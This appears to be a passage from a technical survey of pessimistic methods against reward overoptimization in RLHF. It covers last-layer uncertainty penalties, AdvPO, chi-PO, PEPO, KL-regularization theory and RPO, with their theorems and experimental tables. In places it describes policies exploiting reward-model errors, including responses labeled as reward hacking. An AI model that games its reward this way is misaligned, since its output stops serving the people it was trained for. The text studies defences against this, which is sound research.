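The derivation also doesn't show that pessimism is right, because its caution comes from assuming an adversary. The formula describes what a cautious developer should do, but other assumptions give different results. If the probability that a response counts as optimal is proportional to exp(r/β), the result is β log E[exp(r/β)]. For normal distributions this is μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty becomes a bonus. Averaging the usual training objective over the uncertain reward gives just the mean, because that objective is linear in the reward.

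### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Running several large reward models during training takes a lot of memory and computation. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, describes ensembles that need less of both because their members share a pretrained network and differ only in their last layers or in small sets of added weights. But the members also share that network's errors. Another option is to prompt a language model for a range of scores, as *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) does. A range of 6 to 8, for instance, gives a variance of 1/3 if every value in it is equally likely.

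Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need only one reward model. Its score is θᵀe(x, y), where e(x, y) is the vector of numbers computed just before the last layer and θ contains the last layer's weights. They estimate the uncertainty of a response as

U(x, y) = b √(e(x, y)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(x, y)), with M = λI + the sum of eeᵀ over all responses in the comparisons.

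This is the penalty used for linear models in earlier sections, with the network's features in place of fixed ones. Here b sets the width of the bound, and λ is again a small constant. The program inverts M only once, so each new response takes little extra computation.

The supporting theorem assumes an infinitely wide network and leaves an additional constant error. Another problem is that M adds up the features of individual responses, while comparisons depend only on the differences between them. In Zhu and colleagues' example, people compare responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the comparisons contain no information about the weight on the first feature. Yet after 100 such comparisons, with a negligible λ, the formula gives that feature an uncertainty of only 0.1b. A matrix built from the differences, as in pessimistic maximum likelihood, would reflect the lack of information.

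The uncertainty estimate can still be informative in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies and reward models, with a 13-billion-parameter gold model. During PPO, the estimated uncertainty generally grew as the gap between the learned and gold rewards grew. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, similar in total size, tracked the gap less well and failed to track it on summarization. Increasing the ensemble to five models did not help. The comparison favors the last-layer method partly because its single reward model is larger and probably more accurate.

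### Penalizing each response or the whole policy

Zhang and colleagues also argue that penalizing responses one at a time is too pessimistic. Their alternative, adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), uses one worst-case θ for the whole policy. It chooses the policy that maximizes

min over θ of [average reward of the policy's responses − average reward of the reference responses] − KL penalty,

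where θ ranges over an ellipsoid around the fitted weights. The reference responses are any reasonably good answers, such as those people preferred in the dataset. Let g be the policy's average feature vector minus the reference responses' average. The minimum then lowers the estimated advantage over the reference responses by b√(gᵀM⁻¹g), much as in pessimistic maximum likelihood.

A per-response method instead calculates a penalty for each response and averages the penalties. As in the earlier example of treatment and age, this average is never smaller than the policy-level penalty for the same b. For instance, if half of the policy's responses are longer than the reference and half are shorter by the same amount, the uncertainty about the weight on length cancels out at the policy level.

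This cancellation requires the reward to be linear. If people like answers of moderate length, the long and short answers may both be bad, and the smaller penalty would not reflect that. The proof also compares penalties only at the same b, but developers tune b. Lowering b would shrink the per-response penalty, but that penalty would still apply to long and short answers that offset each other.

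During training, AdvPO subtracts b × e(x, y)ᵀM⁻¹g/√(gᵀM⁻¹g) from the score of each response. The direction g changes with the policy. If the policy's answers become longer on average than the reference answers, longer answers lose reward and shorter ones gain it. This effect is stronger when the comparisons provide little information about length.

The final tests used reward models trained on human preferences. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses once in each order, and people decided the cases where its two judgments conflicted or it declared a tie. Each cell below gives the first method's win and loss percentages, on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 summarization prompts.

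| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer penalty per response vs. PPO | 33.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 30 |
| Last-layer penalty per response vs. ensemble penalty | 39.5 / 31.0 | 64 / 26 |
| AdvPO vs. last-layer penalty per response | 36.0 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| AdvPO vs. PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
| AdvPO vs. AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

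AdvPO beat the per-response penalty on both tasks, but it also used the reference responses, which made a large difference for summaries. Zhang and colleagues don't directly compare the per-response penalty with AdvPO without references, so the benefit of the policy-level bound is unclear. AdvPO's lead over PPO that also used references is better evidence that pessimism itself helped. Some of the dialogue differences, such as the per-response penalty's lead over PPO of 67 wins to 54, are small enough to be due to chance.

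### Distance in a compressed feature space

When ensemble members agree on a wrong score for an unusual response, its features may still show that it is unusual. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a reward model with an information bottleneck, which compresses each response into a short vector s and computes the reward from s alone. The training objective rewards accurate prediction of preferences and penalizes the information that s keeps about the response, to discourage reliance on irrelevant features.

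During reinforcement learning, they subtract γ times the distance

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of s over the starting model's responses. The distance grows fastest in directions in which those responses vary little. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 labeled as reward hacking had much larger distances than other responses.

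With Llama 2 7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, the full method won 50.3 percent of comparisons against a variance-penalized ensemble on helpfulness prompts and lost 15.9 percent, with the rest tied. Much of this lead probably came from the reward model, because against the same reward model without the distance penalty, the full method won only 28.2 percent and lost 24.2 percent. The penalty made more difference on harmlessness prompts, where the full method won 39.2 percent of these comparisons and lost 16.3 percent.

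Miao and colleagues describe the penalty as theoretically equivalent to pessimism. If the reward is linear in s and the compared responses are independent draws from the starting model, the matrix of feature differences is approximately proportional to Σ. The distance then has the same form as the penalty in pessimistic maximum likelihood. But the second condition did not hold in their experiments, because the starting model was trained on shared ChatGPT conversations and the comparisons came from a separate Anthropic dataset.

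The derivation also starts with the worst reward for the whole policy and replaces it with the worst reward for each response, treating the two as equal. As Zhang and colleagues' argument shows, the second can be much more pessimistic. In addition, Σ describes how the starting model's responses vary and does not shrink as people make more comparisons. With a fixed γ, the method penalizes unfamiliar responses even when plenty of preference data show that they are good. (A similar idea for best-of-N sampling measures unfamiliarity by prediction error.)

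### Calibrating the uncertainty

The penalized reward is a reliable lower bound only if the uncertainty estimate is the right size. *SWE-RM* (2025) defines calibration for reward models that predict whether a software agent's attempt will succeed. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the attempts that it scores at 0.7 succeed. If only 50 percent succeed, training gives those attempts 0.2 too much reward on average.

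Nobody can observe a response's true reward, so researchers check predicted preferences instead. *RewardUQ* converts the lower and upper bounds on two responses' rewards into bounds on the probability that people prefer the first response. If the rewards are 2 and 1, each with a margin of 0.5, the predicted probability is σ(1) ≈ 0.73, with a lower bound of σ(1.5 − 1.5) = 0.50 and an upper bound of σ(2.5 − 0.5) ≈ 0.88. If people chose the first response in only 45 percent of pairs with this lower bound, the bound would be 0.05 too high. The calibration error is the average of such excesses over groups of pairs.

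Very wide bounds would pass this test without being useful, so *RewardUQ* also counts how often the intervals of the two rewards do not overlap, and checks whether the model ranks those pairs correctly. In its experiments, the size of the reward model and the network it was initialized from mattered most. Most earlier studies started from general pretrained models, and the results suggest that they would have done better with models already tuned for reward modeling. An improvement is therefore harder to attribute to the uncertainty method when the systems being compared also differ in their underlying networks.

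Preference labels can limit calibration. Hahami and colleagues point out that a response preferred by 51 percent of people may receive the same label as one preferred by 99 percent. They suggest recording degrees of preference and training with the Brier score, the squared error of a predicted probability. The usual logarithmic loss also favors accurate probabilities, so most of the benefit would probably come from the more detailed labels.

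Good calibration on held-out comparisons may not last once training changes the policy. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models had almost equal accuracy on ordinary comparisons, yet they disagreed about the best responses and jointly overrated lists that were rare in the data. Developers need new human judgments of the trained policy's responses to check whether the bounds still hold.

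## Whether staying close to the reference model counts as pessimism

Reward-model ensembles and last-layer penalties are both meant to estimate how uncertain each reward is. Nearly all preference training already includes a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model, which needs no such estimate. If the KL penalty has the same effect as a lower confidence bound, ensembles and last-layer penalties are unnecessary.

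In the three-term proof, a penalty provides pessimism if the estimated reward minus the penalty is at most the true reward for every policy at once. A small excess is tolerable because the proof adds it to the bound on the loss. So the penalty on a policy has to be about as large as the reward model's error on that policy's responses.

### The error follows a ratio of probabilities

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty fails this test. Suppose people compare responses from the reference model, and the reward model's mean squared error on such responses is ε². (Comparisons reveal only differences, so errors here are relative to the reference model's responses.) For a new policy π, let C be the average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over π's own responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

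average error under π ≤ ε√C.

C is a coverage coefficient that uses the average ratio instead of the largest one. It equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, which also appears in the analysis of CQL.

Two policies with nearly the same KL divergence can have very different values of C. Suppose ε = 0.001. The first policy keeps only the 35 percent of the reference model's responses that score highest, in their original proportions. Its KL divergence is about 1.05, C is about 2.9, and its average error is at most 0.0017. The second policy takes a response that the reference model gives once in a million times and gives it 10 percent of the time. Its KL divergence is about 1.06, but C is 10,000, and its average error is 0.1 if the reward model is wrong by 1 on that response and right about everything else.

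A penalty proportional to C handles both cases. For every β above 0,

ε√C ≤ βC + ε²/(4β),

so subtracting βC from the estimated reward gives a lower bound on the true reward, apart from a constant. With β = 0.0005, the constant is 0.0005, and the penalties on the two policies are about 0.0014 and 5.

The KL penalty can also be large enough to cover the error, but only with a much larger weight. Moving a share q of the probability onto a response with reference probability p adds about βq log(q/p) to the penalty and risks an error of q. The penalty covers this error only if β is at least about 1/log(q/p), or 0.07 when p is one in a million and q is close to 1. A dataset of n comparisons provides little information about responses much rarer than one in n, so β has to stay above roughly 1/log n. Halving that weight safely requires squaring the number of comparisons. The weight on a chi-squared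 penalty can shrink much faster, in proportion to 1/√n.

### From DPO to chi-PO

Huang and colleagues turn this idea into chi-squared preference optimization (chi-PO), which changes one line of DPO. They start from the objective

average of r(x, y) − β × [½(C − 1) + KL divergence].

Setting the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero gives

r(x, y) = β φ(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x, with φ(z) = z + log z.

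DPO has the same equation with log z alone. The last term cancels as it does there, which leaves the loss

−log σ(β φ(π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β φ(π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x))),

where y₁ is the preferred response. The algorithm also clips the difference inside σ to between −2R and 2R, where R is the range of the true rewards.

The objective keeps some KL penalty because a purely chi-squared penalty can push a response's probability to exactly zero, which makes it impossible to recover the reward from the policy. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.1. With only the chi-squared penalty, the best policy always gives the first response, so the ratios of its probabilities to the reference model's are 2 and 0. The reward difference computed from these ratios is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 instead of 1. The KL penalty prevents this because it adds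 the logarithm of the ratio, which goes to minus infinity as the ratio approaches zero. Any positive weight on the KL penalty is enough, and the guarantee is the same for all weights up to 1.

The new term tightens the limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL penalty lets the policy make a response up to about e^10, or 22,000, times as likely as it is under the reference model. The mixed penalty allows only about 1 + 1/β = 11 times, up to a constant factor. The first section gave an example of an overrated response with a reference probability of 1 percent. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives that response almost every time under the KL penalty, but only about 9 percent of the time under the mixed penalty.

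The same β does not mean the same strength of regularization, so a fairer question is whether some larger KL weight would do equally well. Huang and colleagues test this in a small bandit problem. In the version for 10,000 comparisons, the reference model gives a safe response with a reward of 0.5 half the time and a bad response with a reward of 0 almost half the time. It also gives two rare responses, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, each once in 20,000 times. There is a 14 percent chance that neither rare response appears in the comparisons, and the reward model may then assign the high reward to the wrong one. The table shows the resulting loss in true reward, compared with always giving the safe response.

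| β | KL penalty | Mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The KL penalty lets the policy move to the wrong rare response when β is small. A large β keeps the policy too close to the reference model under either penalty, and the reference model often gives the bad response. But a KL weight near 0.1 works well in this bandit, so the example doesn't show that every KL weight fails. Huang and colleagues support that claim with a more elaborate construction in an appendix.

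### What chi-PO guarantees

With the best choice of β, chi-PO's loss in true reward, relative to any comparator policy, is at most a constant times

V e^(2R) √(C* log(M/δ)/n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here C* is the comparator's average ratio, M is the number of candidate policies, and V limits the range of the implicit rewards βφ. Only the comparator's coverage matters, as with a lower confidence bound. The guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered candidate policy.

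The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that both responses in each comparison come from the reference model, and that the candidate policies include the best one under the mixed penalty. It also assumes that training finds the minimum of the loss. The best β depends on C*, which nobody knows in advance. If β is chosen without knowing C*, the bound grows with C* instead of √C*, which makes it ten times larger when C* is 100.

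The factor e^(2R) has the same origin as the large constant in pessimistic maximum likelihood. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of this factor, e^(4R), which is about 55 for R = 1 and 485 million for R = 5.

The guarantee also weakens as responses get longer. If a comparator's average ratio is 1.05 per token and the tokens are independent, C* is about 130 for 100 tokens and more than 10^21 for 1,000. The guarantee is therefore informative only for comparators very close to the reference model.

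It also depends on preferences fitting some reward function. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no reward function can fit. A natural goal is then to find a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that data covering one such policy is not enough to find it, however many comparisons there are. The data must also cover policies that do well against the learned policy.

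### Summarizing Reddit posts

Huang and colleagues compared chi-PO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. Both methods started from the same 1-billion-parameter language model, and GPT-4o judged the trained models' summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the data.

| β | Epochs | chi-PO | DPO |
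|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

DPO and chi-PO are practically tied in DPO's standard setup of β = 0.05 and one epoch. Chi-PO tolerates long training and a small β better than DPO does. Some of this advantage would arise from any stronger penalty, because at the same β chi-PO adds a chi-squared penalty to the full KL penalty. Its policies stayed much closer to the reference model. The experiment therefore supports chi-PO as a safeguard against poor settings, but it doesn't show that chi-PO produces better summaries than well-tuned DPO.

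### When other models wrote the responses

Chi-PO measures distance from the reference model on the assumption that the reference model generated the responses in the data, but this is often false. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains responses from many language models, including GPT-4. A response can therefore be rare under the reference model but common in the comparisons, or the reverse. Developers usually can't correct the ratio because they don't know the probabilities a proprietary model assigned to its responses.

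Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, replace the ratio with disagreement among models. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each part. Each policy is a small set of added weights on a shared language model, and its loss is adjusted slightly so that it infers smaller reward differences from the same labels. The policies π₁ to π_L then combine into

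π_out(y | x) ∝ min over j of π_j(y | x) exp(−ζ_j(x)),

where ζ_j(x) is a baseline that puts the policies' implicit rewards on a common scale. This is the best policy under a KL penalty when each response's reward is the lowest of the L implicit rewards.

Using separate data for each policy makes their errors independent. If each policy has at least a one-in-four chance of underestimating a response, the chance that all L policies overestimate it is at most 0.75^L. But a larger L leaves less data for each policy, so L should be no larger than pessimism requires.

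PEPO can sample from π_out without computing the sum over all responses. Suppose the baselines are equal and there are two possible responses, to which one policy gives probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and the other gives 0.2 and 0.8. The minimums are 0.2 and 0.4, so π_out gives the responses probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. PEPO draws a response from the first policy. It accepts the first response with probability 0.2/0.6 and always accepts the second, so it accepts 60 percent of draws on average. When the policies disagree strongly, PEPO rejects most draws and takes longer to answer.

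The guarantee requires only single-policy coverage and no knowledge of where the responses came from. However, it applies only to tables in which every prompt and response has its own entry, and the bound on the loss is proportional to the number of possible responses. For responses of 100 tokens, the bound is vacuous, and the formula for L would require more than 7,500 policies, while Barla and colleagues used two or three in practice. A guarantee for general policy classes and unknown data remains an open problem.

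They trained models on UltraFeedback and compared each with its starting model on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts. The table gives win rates in percent at each method's best epoch. The last column is DPO with an added supervised loss, which the next section explains.

| Starting model | PEPO | chi-PO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

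The standard errors are below 2 points, so PEPO's lead is probably real, but its cause is less clear. PEPO combines several policies while the methods it was compared with use one, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that much of the benefit of reward-model ensembles came from averaging, without any pessimism. The PEPO experiments also took the minimum token by token, a faster approximation that the theorem does not cover.

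### Counting the penalty as part of the goal

So far the measure of success has been the true reward. Other theorists treat the KL penalty as part of the goal and score a policy by

J(π) = average true reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model.

On this measure, learning can be much faster. As the first section showed, J(π) equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence of π from the best policy π*. The shortfall in J is therefore β times that divergence, and it is roughly proportional to the square of the error in the reward. Suppose two responses are equally likely and equally good, β is 1, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher than the other. The shortfall is about 0.0012, and halving the error reduces it to 0.0003. Reward errors typically shrink as 1/√n, so the shortfall shrinks as 1/n.

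Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that this fast rate requires no pessimism. Their greedy method returns the best policy for the unadjusted fitted reward under the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, any policy that is optimal in this sense gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times the probability that the reference model gives it, so data that cover one candidate policy also cover the others to some degree. Wu and colleagues get the same rate for preferences that no reward function fits, where Huang and colleagues proved a negative result for the objective without a penalty.

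Without pessimism, the guarantee includes a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, use pessimism to remove this factor. They subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward before applying the KL penalty, and their guarantee depends only on how well the data cover π*. For example, if half of the reference model's responses have a reward of 1 and the rest 0, π* makes no response more than twice as likely as the reference model does, even at β = 0.1. They also prove that some dependence on the coverage of π* is unavoidable. If the score includes the chi-squared penalty itself, chi-squared penalties need neither pessimism nor a coverage condition, because they keep both the learned policy and the best policy close to the data.

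Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, find the best possible rates, up to logarithmic factors, for problems small enough to store in a table. With S prompts, A responses and a largest ratio of C for π*, the pessimistic method's shortfall is of order SAC/(βn) when β is above √(SAC/n), and √(SAC/n) when β is below it. For one prompt, ten responses, C = 2 and n = 10,000, the rate changes at β = 0.045. Ignoring constants, the shortfall is 0.02 at β = 0.1 and 0.045 at any β below 0.045.

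Three further papers extend these results:

- The forward KL divergence averages over the reference model's responses and mainly penalizes a policy for abandoning them. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, use pessimism to obtain the first 1/n rates for it. Their upper bound grows with C², but their lower bound does not contain C, so how much coverage matters is unsettled.
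- In a game, several players each maximize their own reward. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, get a 1/n rate without pessimism for Nash equilibria, in which the players act independently and none gains by changing its policy alone. The rate is 1/√n for equilibria with coordinated actions.
- When transitions are random, as in a conversation with an unpredictable user, Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proves a 1/n rate for pessimistic value iteration with a KL penalty. For large β, it matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

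The next table compares the guarantees, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. In the last row, K is the number of state-action pairs and H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective number of steps.

| Problem | Pessimism | Shortfall at most | Data must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, Wu and colleagues | no | e^(1/β)/(βn) | one policy |
| KL, large β, Ji and colleagues | yes | SAC/(βn) | π* |
| Chi-squared, Zhao and colleagues (2025) | no | 1/(βn) | no condition |
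| Forward KL, Zhao and colleagues (2026) | yes | SAC²/(βn) | π* |
| Nash equilibrium, m players, Chen and Zhang | no | mCe^(m/β)/(βn) | any change by one player |
| Random transitions, β ≥ 1.4H, Liu | yes | KCH³/(βn) | π* |

The condition for games is demanding because the data must cover everything that one player could do while the others follow the reference policy. The exponential factor also grows with the number of players. At β = 0.1, it rises from 22,000 for one player to 485 million for two.

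### Where the greedy method breaks down

The exponential factor in the greedy guarantee is only an upper bound, so the method might do better in practice, but Liu shows that it can fail when β is small. In Liu's example, a main action leads to a state with permanent rewards three-quarters of the time, while each of thousands of rare actions does so half the time. Most rare actions appear in the data once or not at all. Some succeed on their only trial, and the method without pessimism treats them as certain to succeed.

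With γ = 0.99, a million recorded steps and β up to 2.5, this method has an expected shortfall of at least 8.9, where the largest possible value is 100. The data cover π* well, and the pessimistic method's shortfall goes to zero as the data accumulate. It is unknown whether pessimism is needed at large β, and in one of Liu's simulations there, the method without pessimism did better.

Random transitions also weaken the KL penalty's protection. When transitions are deterministic and the number of steps is fixed, as in plain text generation, no sequence is more than e^(H/β) times as likely under π* as under the reference policy. With random transitions there is no such limit. Liu proves instead that an event with probability p under π* has probability at least e^(−2.75H/β) p^(1 + 6H/β) under the reference policy. At β = 6H, something that π* does 1 percent of the time could be as rare as 6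 in 100,000 in the data.

### Why the two sets of results agree

Huang and colleagues conclude that KL is too weak, while Wu and colleagues conclude that it makes pessimism unnecessary. Both arguments rest on the same factor of e^(1/β). If β is fixed and the score includes the KL penalty, this factor is a constant, and the shortfall still goes to zero as data accumulate. But if the score is true reward alone, β has to shrink, and the factor grows exponentially in 1/β.

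Suppose the best response has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and the reference model produces the best response once in a million times. At β = 0.1, the policy with the highest J produces it only 2 percent of the time, so learning that policy quickly does little for a user who wants the best response. At β = 0.05, the policy with the highest J produces it more than 99 percent of the time, but the factor in the greedy guarantee rises to 485 million.

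A short inequality connects the two measures. For any comparator π and learned policy π̂,

true reward of π − true reward of π̂ ≤ shortfall of π̂ in J + β × KL divergence of π from the reference model.

With the greedy guarantee, the first term is of order e^(1/β)/(βn). Setting β = 2/log n keeps it near 1/√n, but the second term then falls only as 1/log n, the same slow rate as in Huang and colleagues' argument. If rewards have a range of 1 and the comparator has a KL divergence of 5, the second term is 1.1 with 10,000 comparisons and 0.54 with 100 million. With pessimism, the first term stays below about √(SAC/n) however small β is, so β can shrink as 1/√n.

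The KL penalty therefore counts as pessimism, but only when β is large compared with the range of rewards divided by log n. Developers often use smaller values. With rewards that range over 5 points and β = 0.1, the greedy guarantee contains a factor of e^50. Training may stop long before the policy reaches such extreme ratios, which is one reason results in practice can look better than the theory predicts.

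The rate changes again if only the top-ranked response matters. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) measures the true reward lost by always giving the response that the fitted reward ranks first. Without pessimism, this loss shrinks exponentially with n if every reward function the learner considers scores its top response above all others by a fixed margin. The loss is zero once the data rule out every reward function that ranks the wrong response first, even though the fitted policy's other probabilities are still inaccurate.

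This is consistent with the bandit in which the reward model picked the wrong rare response, because Kang fixes the problem and lets the data grow, while Huang and colleagues make the rare responses rarer as n increases. If their probability stays at one in 20,000, the chance that neither appears falls from 14 percent with 10,000 comparisons to about two in a billion with 100,000. A language model always has some responses far rarer than one in n, and two paraphrases of the best answer may have almost the same reward. Kang's margin may therefore not hold for a language model, and there may not be enough data to reach the fast part of the curve.

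## Training against the worst plausible reward

KL and chi-squared penalties depend only on how far a policy moves from the reference model. Max-min methods use the comparisons more directly. They score each policy by its lowest value under any reward function that fits the comparisons well, then choose the policy with the highest score. Pessimistic maximum likelihood does this for linear rewards, but it requires a search over all policies. Newer methods make this practical for language models, either by solving part of the problem with algebra or by training the reward model and the policy against each other.

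### A response that nobody compared

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one prompt and three responses, a, b and c. The responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reference model produces them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The dataset contains a single comparison, in which a was preferred to b.

Suppose rewards must lie between 0 and 1. The best fit is then r(a) = 1 and r(b) = 0, but r(c) can take any value in that range, because c appears in no comparison. If the fitted reward model gives c a reward of 1, ordinary training will not favor a over c.

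An adversary that sees the policy and then picks the worst of the best-fitting reward functions would set r(c) to 0. A policy's lowest value, relative to always giving a, is then minus the total probability it assigns to b and c. The best policy against this adversary therefore always gives a.

DPO has no such protection. Its loss on this dataset is log(1 + [π(b)/π(a)]^β), which reaches its minimum whenever π(b) is zero and π(a) is not. One such policy chooses a and c with probability 1/2 each. Its implicit reward is about 1.6β for c and 0.1β for a, so DPO can rank c above a without any evidence about c.

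Pessimism has its usual cost here. If c were the best response, the max-min policy would still never give it.

### From max-min to DPO with a supervised loss

With more data, many reward functions fit almost equally well, so Liu and colleagues let the adversary trade some accuracy for a lower reward. Their policy solves

max over π, min over r of {η × [average r under π − average r under π_base − β × KL divergence of π from π_ref] + L(r)}.

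L(r) is the average Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons, and a larger η lets the adversary choose a reward that fits them less well. The baseline policy π_base has the same role as the reference vector in pessimistic maximum likelihood.

This is hard to solve directly, because the adversary needs a new reward function for every policy. Liu and colleagues therefore exchange the maximum and the minimum, so that the reward function comes first and the policy second. For a fixed r, the first section gave the best policy under a KL penalty, π_r. Its reward minus the penalty averages β log Z(x), which leaves

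min over r of {η × average of [β log Z(x) − r(x, y₀)] + L(r)},

where y₀ is a response from the baseline policy. Substituting DPO's formula for the implicit reward cancels β log Z(x) and turns L(r) into the DPO loss. Apart from a constant, the result is

DPO loss − ηβ × average of log π(y₀ | x).

The second term is the loss of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO) and use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline. DPO already computes the probabilities of these responses, so the extra term adds almost no computation. In the three-response example, the term raises the probability of a to 1 and so lowers the probability of c to 0.

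Because β log Z(x) is a smooth maximum of the rewards, the adversary's term lowers the highest rewards relative to the reward of a response in the data. In offline control, the log-sum-exp version of CQL does the same to Q-values. RPO therefore applies a conservative value penalty to the implicit rewards of a language model.

For the max-min policy, Liu and colleagues prove that the loss in true reward relative to a comparator is at most of order

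[(1 + e^R)² (C² + 1) + KL divergence of the comparator from π_ref]/√n,

where rewards lie between 0 and R, and C measures how well the comparisons cover the comparator relative to the baseline. The true reward must be among the candidates, and η and β must both shrink as 1/√n. A KL penalty alone is not safe with so small a β, as the previous section showed. As in the guarantees for pessimistic maximum likelihood and chi-PO, the bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

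### When the exchange fails

The order of the maximum and the minimum can matter. In the original problem, the policy has to do well under every plausible reward function. After the two are swapped, the method selects one reward function and returns the best policy for it.

Liu and colleagues prove that the exchange is harmless under two conditions. First, the set of candidate reward functions must be compact (roughly, closed and bounded). Second, for any weighted average of two candidates' objective values, there must be a third candidate that is at least as good for the adversary as that average under every policy. A convex set meets the second condition because it contains every weighted average of its members. Linear rewards form a convex set, but neural networks of a fixed size generally don't, since representing the average of two networks may take a larger one.

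Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without convexity. Their example extends the bandit from the previous section, in which a safe response has a reward of 0.5 and two very rare responses have rewards of 1 and 0. The only two candidate reward functions disagree about which rare response has the reward of 1. With probability at least 6 percent, neither rare response appears in the comparisons. Both candidates then have the same DPO and supervised losses, and RPO may return the policy for the wrong one. If β is at most 1/(2 log n), that policy loses at least 1/16 compared with always giving the safe response, however large n is. With a larger β, the loss can still shrink as slowly as 1/log n.

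The original max-min problem avoids this difficulty because the safe response is worth 0.5 under both candidates, while each rare response is worth 0 under one of them. The difficulty would also disappear after the exchange if the set of candidates were convex. The set would then include the average of the two candidates, which gives each rare response a reward of 0.5, so neither would be worth more than the safe one.

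The example shows that the proof does not extend to neural networks in general, but it is weak evidence that RPO fails in practice, because a neural network can represent far more than two reward functions and some of them may be close to the average. Chi-PO's guarantee does not require convexity.

### Modest gains over DPO

Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, and changed only the loss. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores a model's answers to 160 questions from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 compares the model's answers with its own, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins.

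| Test | Mistral, RPO | Mistral, DPO | Gemma, RPO | Gemma, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.38 | 7.28 | 7.92 | 7.69 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 21.0 | 17.3 | 13.9 | 13.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 23.3 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 15.4 |

RPO is ahead in every row, but mostly by a small margin. In direct comparisons on 150 held-out prompts, it beat DPO 56 percent of the time with Mistral and 54 percent with Gemma. The standard error is about 4 points, so both results could be due to chance.

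Liu and colleagues also found that preferred responses kept a much higher probability under RPO than under DPO. DPO only widens the gap between two responses, so it can make both less probable as long as the rejected one falls faster. RPO adds a term that directly rewards a high probability for preferred responses, so this finding mainly confirms that the term works as designed and doesn't show that the answers are better.

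### Distilling a family of reward models

Huang and colleagues raise the same objection to reward-model distillation, which Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues proposed in 2024. Distillation trains a policy to match a reward model's scores instead of the raw labels. For each pair of responses, the loss is the squared difference between r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) and the corresponding difference in the policy's implicit rewards.

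This prevents one kind of overconfidence. In the three-response example, DPO pushes the probability of b to zero after one comparison. If a reward model scores a 2 points higher than b, distillation with β = 1 trains the policy to make a only about 7 times as likely as b. The reward model can also score pairs that contain c, although its score for c is still a guess.

The pessimistic version uses a family of reward models, in the hope that at least one is reasonably accurate. The policy must match one member of the family, and the method favors the member whose policy keeps the reference model's responses most probable. This follows from the derivation of RPO if the reference model is the baseline and the adversary must choose from the family. However, a finite family, such as the two reward functions in Huang and colleagues' example, is not convex.

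### PET: correcting the reward model first

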